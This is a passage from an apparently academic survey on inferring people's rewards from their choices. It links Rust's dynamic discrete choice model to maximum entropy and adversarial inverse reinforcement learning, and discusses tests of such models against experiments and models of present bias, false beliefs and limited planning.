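E[Σₜ γᵗ (Σₖ θₖ fₖ(sₜ,aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ))] − Σₖ θₖ μₖ

For given multipliers, the last term is fixed. What remains is an MDP whose reward is Σₖ θₖ fₖ(s,a) plus a bonus for randomising. In each state, the policy must then maximise

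Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

As π(a) increases, this sum changes at a rate of Q(a) − log π(a) − 1. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise shifting probability from one action to another would increase the sum. So Q(a) − log π(a) is the same number m for every action, and π(a) = exp(Q(a) − m). Because the probabilities add up to one, m = log Σₐ exp(Q(a)), and π(a) is the softmax rule with σ = 1. Substituting this rule into the sum gives V(s) = m, so Q satisfies the soft Bellman equation.

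It remains to find the multipliers. Those that satisfy the constraints maximise Σₖ θₖ μₖ − V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Apart from notation, this is the discounted log-likelihood that Zeng and colleagues later used. Its slope in θₖ is

μₖ − E[Σₜ γᵗ fₖ(sₜ,aₜ)]

or the observed total minus the total that the current weights predict. Suppose the machine's owner starts with a good machine. Under her true rewards, her discounted number of replacements averages 3.27. If the analyst's current guess for the replacement cost is 3 instead of 2, the model predicts only 1.90. The guess is therefore too high, and the analyst lowers it until the two totals agree.

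### Why the two models are the same

Rust's owner receives shocks and no bonus, while the owner in the entropy model receives a bonus and no shocks. Their behaviour is nevertheless identical. Kang proves this by comparing what each does in a single state, for any given Q:

1. Rust's owner takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). Her choice probabilities follow the softmax rule, and the highest total averages σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/σ).
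2. The other owner maximises the average of Q plus σ times the entropy. By the argument above, with Q divided by σ, she has the same choice probabilities and the same value.
3. Both therefore have the same soft Bellman equation. It has exactly one solution, so they have the same Q in every state and the same policy.

With the same transitions and starting state, they also generate the same distribution of histories, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them.

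The entropy bonus equals what the owner in Rust's model gains on average from her shocks. As in the economists' two-step method, the shock to a chosen action averages −σ log π(a|s). Averaging this over her actions gives σ times the entropy of her choices, which is 0.68 a month for a worn machine.

The proof needs the same rewards, discount factor and transition probabilities in both models, as well as Rust's three assumptions about the shocks. The noise scale must equal the weight on entropy, and the entropy must be causal, a point that econirl's *Soft Bellman and DDC-MaxEnt Equivalence* also stresses. The shocks should average zero, though a nonzero average would only shift every Q by the same amount and leave the choices unchanged.

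For the two fields' estimates of θ to agree as well, the reward must be linear in the features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that the slope of Rust's likelihood then also equals the observed feature totals minus the expected ones. The derivation assumes no discounting. With discounting, the two match only if the likelihood gives later choices less weight, whereas Rust weighted every month equally. Both versions of the likelihood target the same θ if the model is right, but their estimates can differ in a small sample or when the reward formula is wrong.

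Sanghvi and colleagues also bring the estimators of Hotz and Miller and of Aguirregabiria and Mira into the same framework. All of these methods fit a softmax policy to the choices but differ in the policy they use to value the future. Machine-learning researchers can therefore use the economists' shortcuts to avoid solving the soft Bellman equation for every candidate reward.

### What the noise means

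The equivalence concerns behaviour. It does not settle why choices vary, and the same softmax probabilities have at least four explanations:

- **Unseen payoffs.** In Rust's model, the person responds to real advantages that the analyst has not recorded.
- **Mistakes.** In Ramachandran and Amir's model, she tries to take the best action and sometimes fails.
- **A taste for variety.** If the entropy bonus is part of what she wants, she prefers mixing her choices to repeating them. Rawat and Rust doubt this as a description of people, since it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of her own policy.
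- **A cost of information.** Rawat and Rust describe a model by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015) in which a person decides how closely to examine her options before choosing. If the cost of examining them depends on entropy in the right way, and the options look alike beforehand, her choices follow the softmax rule.

Suppose a commuter has two routes to work. Each morning the analyst records a reward of 1 for one route and 0 for the other, and which route gets the 1 varies unpredictably. With σ = 1, she takes the route with the higher recorded reward 73% of the time. An assistant that sees the same records could leave the choice to her, always pick that route, or copy her by picking it at random 73% of the time. The table gives her average welfare in each case.

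| Explanation | She chooses | Assistant picks the better route | Assistant copies her frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen payoffs | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Mistakes | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Taste for variety | 1.31 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Cost of information | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

If she makes mistakes, the assistant should take over. If she has reasons the assistant can't see, such as an errand on the way, taking over makes her worse off. Copying her is even worse, because the assistant's random choices don't match her errands. Copying her is better than taking over only if she values variety for its own sake. If examining the routes takes effort, that effort lowers her welfare by 0.11 from 0.73, and she gains from an assistant that already knows which route is better.

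Her record of choices is the same in every row, so the analyst needs other evidence. Telling her each morning which route is better should make her more consistent if she lacked information, but should change nothing if she was running errands. She could also say why she took the slower road.

When choices affect the future, the explanations can imply different behaviour for the same rewards. In the machine example, the chance of replacing a worn machine was 41% in Rust's model, 44% for an owner who expects her own future mistakes and 48% for one who doesn't. An analyst can use these differences to tell the explanations apart only if she already knows the rewards. Otherwise, a different replacement cost can account for the difference, as in the example with 2.27.

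Machine-learning researchers often call the softmax rule Boltzmann rationality and use it as a model of bounded rationality. But Rust's agent is fully rational. He knows the transition probabilities, plans without limit and always takes the best action given everything he knows. So a good fit to the softmax rule isn't evidence either way about whether people make mistakes. Rawat and Rust think people do fall short of full rationality, since the program AlphaZero beats every human at chess. They note that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational people.

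### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum causal entropy IRL originally required known transition probabilities and a list of states. Adversarial methods avoid both requirements by training two neural networks against each other, a policy that acts in the environment and a discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's, while the policy learns to make the two harder to tell apart. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced this approach in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL can copy an expert well, but the discriminator's score is unreliable as a reward in a new environment because it depends on how often the expert visits each state, which depends on the transitions.

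Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine (2018) designed adversarial IRL to separate the reward from the transitions. Their discriminator gives the probability that a step from s to s′ by action a came from the expert as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π is the current policy, g is supposed to become the reward, and h is supposed to absorb the potential shaping that choices can't reveal. Rawat and Rust describe a test with a simulated four-legged ant that lost the use of two legs after training. The ant trained with GAIL failed completely, while an ant trained on the reward from adversarial IRL learned a new way to crawl.

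Kang examines when this separation works. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can only guess, so D = 1/2 and exp(f) = π(a|s). The contest has then recovered log π(a|s) for the expert, which Hotz and Miller's method obtains by counting choices. To get from there to the reward, g and h must be the only way to split f. Kang proves that g equals the true reward up to a constant under these conditions:

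- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
- Each action leads to one certain next state.
- Every state can follow some state, and the states are sufficiently connected. Two states count as linked if both can follow the same state, and a chain of such links must join any two.
- The policy matches the expert exactly, and the networks can represent the solution.

The machine with free replacement meets the conditions on rewards and transitions. If a good machine is worth 1 more than a worn one, with γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the owner now replaces the machine 71% of the time in either state. The log odds of replacing a good machine are 0.9, and under f they must equal 0.9 × [h(good) − h(worn)], so h(good) − h(worn) = 1. Replacement is equally likely in both states and leads to the same next state, so g(good) − h(good) must equal g(worn) − h(worn). Therefore g(good) − g(worn) = 1,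 which is correct.

If replacement costs 2 again, with the usual rewards, the log odds of replacing are −1.37 for a good machine and −0.37 for a worn one. 0.9 × [h(good) − h(worn)] can't equal both, so no reward that depends only on the state fits this owner's choices. If g may also depend on the action, every choice of h fits, and the reward is as undetermined as before.

Uncertain outcomes cause a separate difficulty because h(s′) then depends on which state follows, while log π(a|s) does not, so the two sides may never match. A later variant removes this mismatch by replacing h(s′) with its expected value. But Kang shows that the split is still unique only if the actions lead to sufficiently different distributions over next states.

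Most economic choices involve rewards that depend on the action, such as the price of buying something. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, therefore added an anchor when they applied adversarial IRL to readers of serial fiction. Readers can stop at any episode, and the researchers set the reward for stopping, and the value of everything after it, to zero, as economists usually do. According to Kang's analysis, this assumption guarantees the right reward only when the outcome of each action is certain, which isn't the case here because readers don't know what the next episode will bring.

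## From 2006: testing inferred rewards under new conditions

In the two-state machine example, the true rewards and the rewards inferred using a wrong anchor fitted the owner's choices equally well, but they predicted opposite responses once new upkeep stopped good machines from wearing out. Testing them on held-out months from before the change would not have shown which was right, because both reward functions make the same predictions for those months.

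A good fit can also mislead because economists usually try several models and adjust them until they match the main patterns in the data. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Todd and Wolpin (2023) call this data mining and note that it biases tests on the same data towards accepting the model. They recommend estimating the model on one group of people and predicting the choices of another group who face different rules.

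### Holding back a group

Randomised experiments suit this purpose well. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of preferences and unrecorded circumstances, so if a model's forecast fails by more than chance would explain, the model is at fault. Wise (1985) estimated a model of housing demand on families without a rent subsidy and used it to forecast the choices of families offered one in an experiment. According to Todd and Wolpin's survey, few researchers followed this example over the next two decades.

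A rule change can replace an experiment. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) studied a firm whose pension plan encouraged workers to stay until 55 and to leave before 65. In 1982 the firm offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire. A forward-looking model fitted only to earlier data predicted the departures better than a standard statistical model with no explicit planning.

Holding back data leaves the analyst with less to learn from. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2016) analysed this trade-off by imagining a policymaker who hires two modellers and rewards them for fit. Modellers who see all the data have an incentive to tailor their models to it. In a numerical example, the policymaker did best by giving them data from only the treatment group or only the control group.

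Which group to hold out for testing depends on what the analyst needs to estimate. If some people are ashamed to claim welfare, for example, the analyst can't estimate how much the shame matters from a control group that never had the chance to claim it. The analyst would have to fit the model to people who were offered welfare and predict the choices of those who weren't.

### School subsidies in rural Mexico

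Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin revived Wise's approach in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006). Their working paper, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003), describes the model and its forecasts in detail.

The Mexican programme PROGRESA paid poor families whose children attended at least 85% of school days. The grants rose with the child's grade and were larger for girls in grades 7 to 9. The grants and some health benefits together came to about a quarter of an average family's income. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to it and 186 to a control group. Payments began in autumn 1998.

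Each year, a couple in the model decides whether to have another child. They also decide whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from age 12, works for pay. The couple values consumption, children and schooling, and plans ahead until the woman is 59. The model allows three types of family with permanently different preferences and earnings, whereas Rust's model ruled out lasting unrecorded differences between buses.

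Todd and Wolpin estimated the model on landless households. They used data on 1,362 control families from 1997 and 1998, and on 1,949 families in the programme villages from 1997, before the payments began. They held back the data on what the programme families did in 1998.

None of the families in the estimation data had received a grant, and school was free, so there were no past changes in its price to learn from. Todd and Wolpin relied on children's wages instead, because a child who goes to school gives up a wage. They explain the idea with a family that has one child and no foresight. Let w be the wage and v the average value of school to the parents, both in pesos. If the value varies around v with a normal shock of standard deviation σ, the parents choose school with probability

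P(school) = 1 − F((w − v)/σ)

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. A grant of b pesos for attending replaces w with w − b. Suppose that 60% of children attend school where they could earn 6,000 pesos a year, and 70% where they could earn 4,000. If the families are otherwise alike, a grant of 2,000 should raise attendance in the first place to 70%.

This assumes that parents treat a peso of grant money like a peso of wages, and that something shifts wages without affecting how much parents value school. Todd and Wolpin used distance to the nearest city as the thing that shifts wages. If parents near cities also care more about education, the model will mispredict how parents respond to money.

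### Forecasts and results

The table compares the model's forecasts for 1998 with actual attendance in the programme villages.

| Children | Forecast | Actual | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 6–11 | 97.1% | 98.7% | −1.6 |
| Boys 6–11 | 97.1% | 98.5% | −1.4 |
| Girls 12–15 | 74.9% | 74.4% | +0.5 |
| Boys 12–15 | 77.1% | 76.3% | +0.8 |
| Girls 12–15, behind in school | 72.3% | 71.4% | +0.9 |
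| Boys 12–15, behind in school | 72.9% | 71.6% | +1.3 |
| Girls 12–15, behind, finished grade 6 | – | – | +7.2 |
| Boys 12–15, behind, finished grade 6 | – | – | +8.4 |

The forecasts for ages 12 to 15 are closer than anyone could have counted on. With 223 girls and 262 boys in the sample, chance alone gives the actual rates a standard error of nearly 3 points. The errors were larger within narrower age groups. At ages 14 and 15, the forecast was 6 points too low for girls and 4.4 points too high for boys. (The published figures by age imply a forecast nearly 3 points too low for all girls aged 12 to 15, which doesn't match the table.)

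The largest errors were for children who had finished primary school late and had to decide whether to stay in school. The larger grants for grades 7 to 9 were meant for children at this stage. But the experiment measured the programme's effect on this small group imprecisely, so part of the error may be due to chance.

Predicting attendance is also easier than predicting the effect of the grants, because most children would have gone to school anyway. For girls aged 12 to 15, the measured effect was 7.9 to 10.3 percentage points, depending on the method of comparison. The model predicted 10.1 for girls in the programme villages. It predicted an effect of similar size for boys, but the measured effect was smaller and usually not statistically significant. In the full sample, which includes families with land, boys responded about as much as girls, so the landless boys may have been an unusual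 group.

The predicted effect of 10.1 is the model's forecast of attendance with the grant minus actual attendance without it. But the model tended to underpredict attendance without the grant by a few points. Subtracting the model's own forecast of attendance without the grant would therefore have given a larger effect, probably too large for girls as well.

### What the grants could test

Todd and Wolpin estimate that the value of consumption rises almost linearly, so a grant works much like a fixed sum added to the reward for attending school. Kalouptsidi and colleagues showed that every reward function that fits the original choices gives the same prediction for such a change. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether the model had the right anchor, though it could have shown that parents respond differently to grants and wages, or that the model had the wrong noise scale in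 pesos.

It was also a poor test of whether parents plan ahead. Leite, Narayan and Skoufias (2015) predicted the effects of PROGRESA and a similar programme in Ecuador with a model in which parents don't plan ahead and decide about each child separately, and Todd and Wolpin describe those forecasts as reliable too.

After checking the model, Todd and Wolpin used it to compare grants that nobody had tried. They simulated ending the grants for grades 3 to 5, which nearly all children attended anyway, and raising the later grants by 43%, which kept the cost per family the same. In the simulation, this added 0.14 years of schooling for girls and 0.11 for boys over a whole childhood, beyond the 0.54 years from the original grants. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2012) also found a large benefit from moving money to later grades, using a model that treats each child separately and lets grants and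 wages have different effects.

These forecasts vary the size of the grants, so they require no more knowledge of the anchor than the experiment did. But they assume that children's wages stay the same. If many children left work for school, employers might have to pay those still working more, which would draw some children back to work.

### Forecasts that failed

Lise, Seitz and Smith (2015) tested a model of job search against a Canadian experiment, the Self-Sufficiency Project. The project offered long-term welfare recipients an earnings supplement for up to three years if they found full-time work within 12 months. The researchers set the model's parameters using only the control group, separately for British Columbia and New Brunswick, and then predicted how quickly people offered the supplement would move from welfare to work.

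The forecast matched the experiment very well in British Columbia, but in New Brunswick the model predicted that more people would move into work than did. Adding the treatment group to the data changed the estimates for New Brunswick but not for British Columbia. The model could match the New Brunswick results only with a higher cost of searching for a job than in British Columbia.

That cost may be real, but the New Brunswick data can't confirm it, because the researchers used those data to choose it. Leaving an obstacle out of the model, such as a lack of full-time jobs, might have produced the same error. The failed forecast shows that something in the model was wrong for New Brunswick, but not whether it was the rewards.

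Angelucci and Attanasio (2013) found a clearer cause for a failed prediction when they studied PROGRESA's extension to cities. They estimated how the share of household spending on food changes as total spending rises. The share falls, so their model implied that the cash transfers would reduce it. Comparisons with households in areas without the programme showed that it rose.

PROGRESA paid the money to women, and Angelucci and Attanasio suspected that this gave the women more say over spending. In households headed by single women, the relation between total spending and food remained stable after the programme began. This supports their explanation, though single women may differ from married couples in other ways. Their original model, like Todd and Wolpin's model of schooling, assumed that each household has one set of preferences. When husband and wife want different things, the inferred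 reward partly reflects who controls the money, and a programme that shifts this control can make the estimate wrong.

### Two models that pass

A successful forecast may also be consistent with several explanations. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) studied an experiment with 120 schools in rural India, half of which paid teachers by the number of days they came to work. Cameras with tamper-proof clocks recorded attendance. The other schools paid a flat salary and made random checks.

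The researchers modelled teachers' daily decisions about whether to attend, allowing for the effect on their pay at the end of the month. They estimated the model on teachers who had the incentive, then predicted attendance without the incentive. Because the prediction was accurate, they concluded that the cameras had little effect beyond the money. They then used the model to design a pay scheme that would achieve the same attendance for 22% less.

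Two versions of the model with different assumptions about teachers' preferences predicted the control group's attendance about equally well, so either may be adequate for forecasting attendance under a flat salary. To choose between them, the researchers would need conditions under which the two versions make different predictions.

### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2024) used far more data, but its test conditions differed much less from its training conditions. The researchers collected two weeks of trips by people using the app's navigation and split them by date into 110 million for training and 10 million for testing. Their road network has about 200 million states, each a stretch of road.

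Solving the soft Bellman equation on such a network is slow. The researchers' algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, applies it only for the next H steps and assumes that the driver then follows the best route to her destination. This assumption covers several earlier methods:

- With H = 0, she always takes the best route, as in margin-based methods.
- With H = 1, she chooses the next road by the softmax rule and plans as if she will make no later errors, as in Ramachandran and Amir's model.
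- With no limit on H, the algorithm becomes maximum entropy IRL.

H = 10 gave the best results and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all routes over the next stretch and approximate the rest. The evidence for this is weak, because their algorithm matched 50.3% of driving routes in the nine test cities, compared with 50.1% for the next-best method (p = 0.051).

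The headline gain of 16 to 24% in route quality refers to how often the model's best route exactly matched the driver's route. Worldwide, exact matches for cars rose from 42.8% with travel times and hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which worldwide data were not available. Average overlap with the driver's route, which also counts partial matches, rose less, from 69% to 72%.

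Much of the gain came from giving each road segment its own reward, and these rewards make up most of the model's 360 million parameters. In the nine cities, the hand-tuned method matched 42.7% of car routes. The new algorithm matched 46.3% with a neural network that used only general features such as distance and road type, and 49.3% with segment rewards and no network.

Some of these segment rewards correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave it a large positive reward. The reward improves the predictions, but it doesn't mean that drivers like the road for its own sake. If Google corrected the map and kept the extra reward, the model would send too many drivers that way.

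The test trips took place on the same roads within the same fortnight, so a reward learned for a road segment was still useful, but a newly built road would have no learned reward. Barnes and colleagues tested their regional models outside the regions where they were trained, and accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to local preferences, though differences in roads and map errors could also reduce accuracy.

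Matching routes also can't reveal potential shaping, even if a road is closed. The study uses no discounting and the outcome of each turn is certain, so shaping changes the total reward of every route between the same two points by the same amount.

An exact match also doesn't show that a route is good for the driver, because a prediction scores full marks for matching a detour that she takes out of habit. Navigation systems may have influenced the routes in the data, since their users see a recommendation before they choose.

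### Serial fiction

Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) had a commercial reason to predict behaviour under new conditions. Their data cover 15 months of reading and payments on a platform for serial fiction. The econirl documentation describes a reader's choices as reading on, waiting or leaving for good. They used adversarial IRL with leaving as the anchor, and allowed rewards to differ between groups of readers. According to the abstract in *Selected Abstracts*, two groups, one that pays to read on and one that waits for free access, account for most reading and nearly all purchases.

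The researchers then simulated changes in the platform's rules. In the simulations, giving a reader free access can lead that reader to buy more later, and delays can shift readers towards paying. Prices that depend on an episode's content raise revenue without reducing overall use. The abstract doesn't describe any test of these forecasts against a real rule change.

A test of inferred rewards under new conditions could use changes like those Lee, Kumar and Sudhir studied. A US fiction platform shortened the waits for free episodes by different amounts across 10,000 series with more than a million users. Shorter waits increased reading. Moderate cuts could also raise revenue, but drastic ones could reduce paid reading because readers had less reason to pay. The researchers measured these effects by comparing similar series and did not infer rewards.

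Predicting these results from earlier choices would be a harder test of rewards than the Mexican grants were. A shorter wait makes the next episode free sooner, which changes the transitions, so the forecast can depend on the anchor. If leaving at a cliffhanger is unpleasant, Lee, Sudhir and Wang's anchor is wrong there, and their model will attribute to the story some of the reading that people do to avoid that feeling. The model could still fit every choice under the old waits but mispredict choices under the new ones.

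A model could pass this test and still be wrong about what is good for readers. A reader who pays at a cliffhanger and regrets it the next morning may pay again at the next one. A model that treats each purchase as a gain to her can correctly predict the second purchase.

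## From 2015: modelling specific human limits

The softmax rule can describe a reader who occasionally buys an episode by mistake, but not one who makes the same purchase every night and regrets it every morning, because it treats errors as independent and makes large ones rare. Under this rule, a person choosing between two options picks one that is worse by 5σ, where σ is the noise scale, only 0.7% of the time. If she chooses one option more than half the time, the analyst has to conclude that she prefers it, whatever the value of σ.

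*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. The softmax rule would interpret her smoking as a strong preference for it. That interpretation would predict her behaviour well, but an assistant that acted on it would keep supplying her with cigarettes.

Since 2015, researchers have replaced parts of the standard model with equations for particular limits, such as temptation, false beliefs or planning only a few steps ahead. They have inferred these limits from people's choices, either along with the reward or instead of it. Each new equation also gives the analyst another way to explain the same choices, so these models are useful only with data that distinguish the limit from a preference.

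### Temptation on the way to lunch

Someone may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. A constant discount factor γ rules this out, because each day's delay multiplies value by the same amount. Hyperbolic discounting allows it by giving a reward delayed by d days a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, while $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days about 3.4.

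When the thirtieth day comes, this person will want the $100 after all. Her behaviour therefore depends on whether she expects to change her mind. Evans and colleagues write the value of an action at delay d as

Q_d(s,a) = r(s,a)/(1 + kd) + E[Q_{d+1}(s′,a′)]

The person always chooses actions by applying the softmax rule to Q₀. A naive person thinks her later self will weigh delays as she does now, so she predicts the next action a′ from Q_{d+1}. A sophisticated person knows her later self will also give full weight to whatever is immediate, so she predicts a′ from Q₀.

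Suppose Alice and Beth are walking to lunch. A donut gives a reward of 10 on arrival and −6 one step later. A vegetarian café gives nothing on arrival and 16 one step later. One donut shop is three steps away. A second shop of the same chain is four steps away, on the direct route to the café, which takes six steps. A detour to the café avoids both shops and takes eight. With k = 1 and no noise, the options have these values:

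| | Nearer donut shop | Donut shop on the way | Café, direct | Café, by detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| At the door of the shop on the way | – | 7.0 | 4.0 | – |

Alice is naive, so she sets out for the café by the direct route and ends up eating donuts. Beth is sophisticated and knows she would give in at the door, so she takes the detour.

Under the standard model, the analyst can explain Alice's walk only as the result of a lot of noise. If she wanted donuts, she should have gone to the nearer shop, and if she wanted the café, she should have walked on. But if Alice is naive, the analyst can infer quite a lot about her rewards from the walk. The café must be worth more to her than a donut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the shop.

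### Comparing the model with human judges

To infer rewards from such walks, Evans and colleagues started with equal probabilities for a range of rewards, beliefs, noise levels and values of k, and for whether the walker was naive, sophisticated or consistent. They then updated these probabilities with Bayes' rule. In one test, the walker ate at the donut chain twice and reached the café once, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency made it more probable that she preferred the donuts, and could explain the detour only as noise.

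Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café. The paper gives a 95% margin of 7 points, but for 50 yes-or-no answers it should be about 14, so the result is compatible with an even split. The result still suggests that people don't simply assume someone likes best what she chooses most often.

Subjects' explanations depended heavily on background knowledge. One group of 120 subjects had already seen the walker go to the café twice and knew she was well informed. They rated temptation the most plausible explanation for walks like Alice's and Beth's. Other subjects, who lacked this background, wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that the walker didn't know about the nearer donut shop, liked the second one better, or had gone to look for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation,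 because temptation fits the walks only for a narrow range of rewards.

The comparison shows that the model's inferences are somewhat like an onlooker's, but onlookers can be wrong. The lunch trips in these experiments were hypothetical, so there was no true preference to check the answers against. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

### Present bias or an unpleasant appointment

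Economists mostly use a simpler version of the same idea, in which everything after the present period loses a fixed share of its weight. The value of an action is then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + bγ E[V(s′)]

where b, between 0 and 1, is the present-bias factor. V(s′) discounts later periods by γ alone, but it depends on what the person expects her later selves to do. (Economists usually write β for b and δ for γ, which gives β a third meaning.) A sophisticated person knows her own b. A completely naive one believes that it will be 1 from the next period on, and a partially naive one expects something in between.

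Suppose a medical screening gives a woman an immediate disutility of 1.6σ and a later benefit worth 2σ after ordinary discounting. With b = 0.72, the benefit counts for only 1.44σ on the day, so she attends 46% of the time. An analyst who assumes b = 1 can fit this attendance rate by inferring a disutility of 2.16σ, and will conclude that the screening isn't worth it to her, even though by her own long-run standards the benefit of 2σ outweighs the disutility of 1.6σ.

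Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, a working paper published in a journal in 2015, studied why nearly a quarter of American women did not have mammograms as advised. To separate impatience from dislike of the test, they used variables that should affect a woman's future health but not how unpleasant the appointment is, such as whether her mother was alive or had died after the age of 70. They estimated b at about 0.72 and the b that women expected of their later selves at about 0.99. If these estimates are right, the women put appointments off while believing they would hardly do so next time. But a mother's early death might also make the test more frightening, and the variable would then affect dislike of the test as well.

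Fang and Wang's main theorem is also mathematically empty, as Abbring and Daljord (2019) showed in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*. The theorem says that choices determine b, the expected b and γ for almost all data sets that the model could generate, where "almost all" allows exceptions that have zero volume among all conceivable data sets. But the model has more equations than unknowns, so the data sets it can generate have zero volume, like a line drawn on a plane, and all of them can be exceptions. Abbring and Daljord give a toy example in which three measurements all equal a₁ + a₂. The theorem's conclusion holds for this model too, although no data could separate a₁ from a₂.

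The estimates may still be right. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025, written in 2020), Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov think the parameters may be identified after all. They prove that without restrictions on rewards, every combination of b and γ fits the choices perfectly. They also show that for sophisticated people, two suitable exclusion restrictions narrow the possibilities to a finite number of pairs.

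Telling those pairs apart requires very precise data. Suppose b is 0.7 and γ is 0.95. A reward one period away then has a weight of bγ = 0.665, and one two periods away has a weight of bγ² = 0.632. Dividing the second weight by the first gives γ. An analyst who measures the first weight 5% too high and the second 5% too low gets γ = 0.86 and b = 0.81, which most people would read as much milder present bias, even though the product bγ is off by only 5%. In simulations, Abbring and colleagues also estimated the product precisely but b and γ poorly.

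They suggest looking for changes of mind instead. If the woman decides today about a screening in two years' time, b applies equally to its drawbacks and its benefits, so it cancels and she wants to go, but on the day she may not want to. A consistent woman who dislikes the test would decline both in advance and on the day. Willingness to commit in advance is also evidence of inconsistency, but only in people who foresee their change of mind. Women who expect a b of 0.99 would see little reason to pay for a binding appointment, so a lack of interest in commitment doesn't show that someone is consistent.

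Another source of information is an action that ends the decision problem for good. According to Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023), in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, researchers can use such an action to identify the discount factors and rewards of both naive and sophisticated people, provided that rewards stay the same over time and the problem has a last period. For non-exponential discounting in general, however, Skalse and Abate (2025) show that behaviour alone usually leaves the reward too uncertain to determine the best policy.

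### Where tennis players think they should serve

To model false beliefs, the analyst puts the person's own transition probabilities p̂ into Q in place of the true ones. The distrustful machine owner showed why this is dangerous when the reward is unknown, since a higher replacement cost explained her choices just as well. Tennis avoids that difficulty because the reward is known, so the value of a serve is simply the server's believed chance of winning the game:

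Q(s,a) = Σ p̂(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Suppose a player can serve left or right and serves left 60% of the time, although her serves to the right win more games. If she cares only about winning, she must believe that serving left is better by 0.41σ, and the results show that she is mistaken. If she might also find serving right more tiring, the analyst can't conclude that she is mistaken.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, applied this reasoning to leading professionals, using volunteers' point-by-point records of matches. Players could serve left, right or at the body. The state included the score and the directions of the last two first serves, because repeating a direction may improve the serve or the return. This gave 324 states. An unrestricted model would have needed 4,536 parameters for each pair of players, so the researchers used a formula with 44 parameters.

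If both players chose their strategies perfectly, every direction that a server uses would give the same chance of winning the game. The researchers rejected this hypothesis for most of the players they analysed, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic. They calculated that Nadal would win 91.5% of his service games against Djokovic, instead of 71%, if he chose the best directions. The figure is so high partly because tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55% of points wins 62.3% of games.

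Nadal couldn't keep up that rate, because the calculation assumes that Djokovic doesn't adapt, and the best strategy is predictable enough for an opponent to learn. Choosing the best of several estimated options also tends to exaggerate the gain. Anderson and colleagues checked for this by redrawing the probabilities at random within their margin of error, and the players' actual strategies still did worse. Researchers who treat each point as a separate contest have reached a different conclusion. Using data on nearly 500,000 serves, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) confirmed earlier findings that serves in different directions win equally often.

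To find out why the players fell short, Anderson and colleagues fitted three models, in which the server tries to win the current serve, the current point or the whole game. The serve model failed because players serve differently when they have a second serve in reserve. The game model fitted only if players were much too pessimistic about their serves. The point model usually fitted best, and given the beliefs it implies, the players' choices were close to optimal. The researchers therefore attribute most of the loss to mistaken beliefs. Looking only as far as the current point isn't necessarily a mistake, since winning the point is usually the best way to win the game.

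The three models imply different beliefs for the same serves, so the analyst has to model the server's foresight correctly before trusting the inferred beliefs.

### How far ahead people plan

A person who plans h steps ahead values an action by

Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V_{h−1}(s′)]

where V_{h−1} comes from the same calculation with one step fewer, and V₀ is a rough guess about everything beyond the horizon, or zero. Jacob and colleagues (2023) call such a limit on computation a latent inference budget, and infer it together with the person's goals.

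Short horizons can be hard to detect. If the owner of the two-state machine considers only the current month, she replaces a worn machine 27% of the time. The figure is 43% with a horizon of two months, 40% with three, and 41% with unlimited foresight. Planning beyond the second month makes almost no difference because a replacement wears out so quickly. To measure the horizon, the analyst needs choices with more distant consequences, such as a bonus six months away. Someone with a γ of 0.5 per month still gives that bonus a weight of 1.6%, and responds more strongly as it gets closer. Someone who plans three months ahead and assumes zero value after that ignores the bonus until it comes within those three months, then abruptly starts responding to it.

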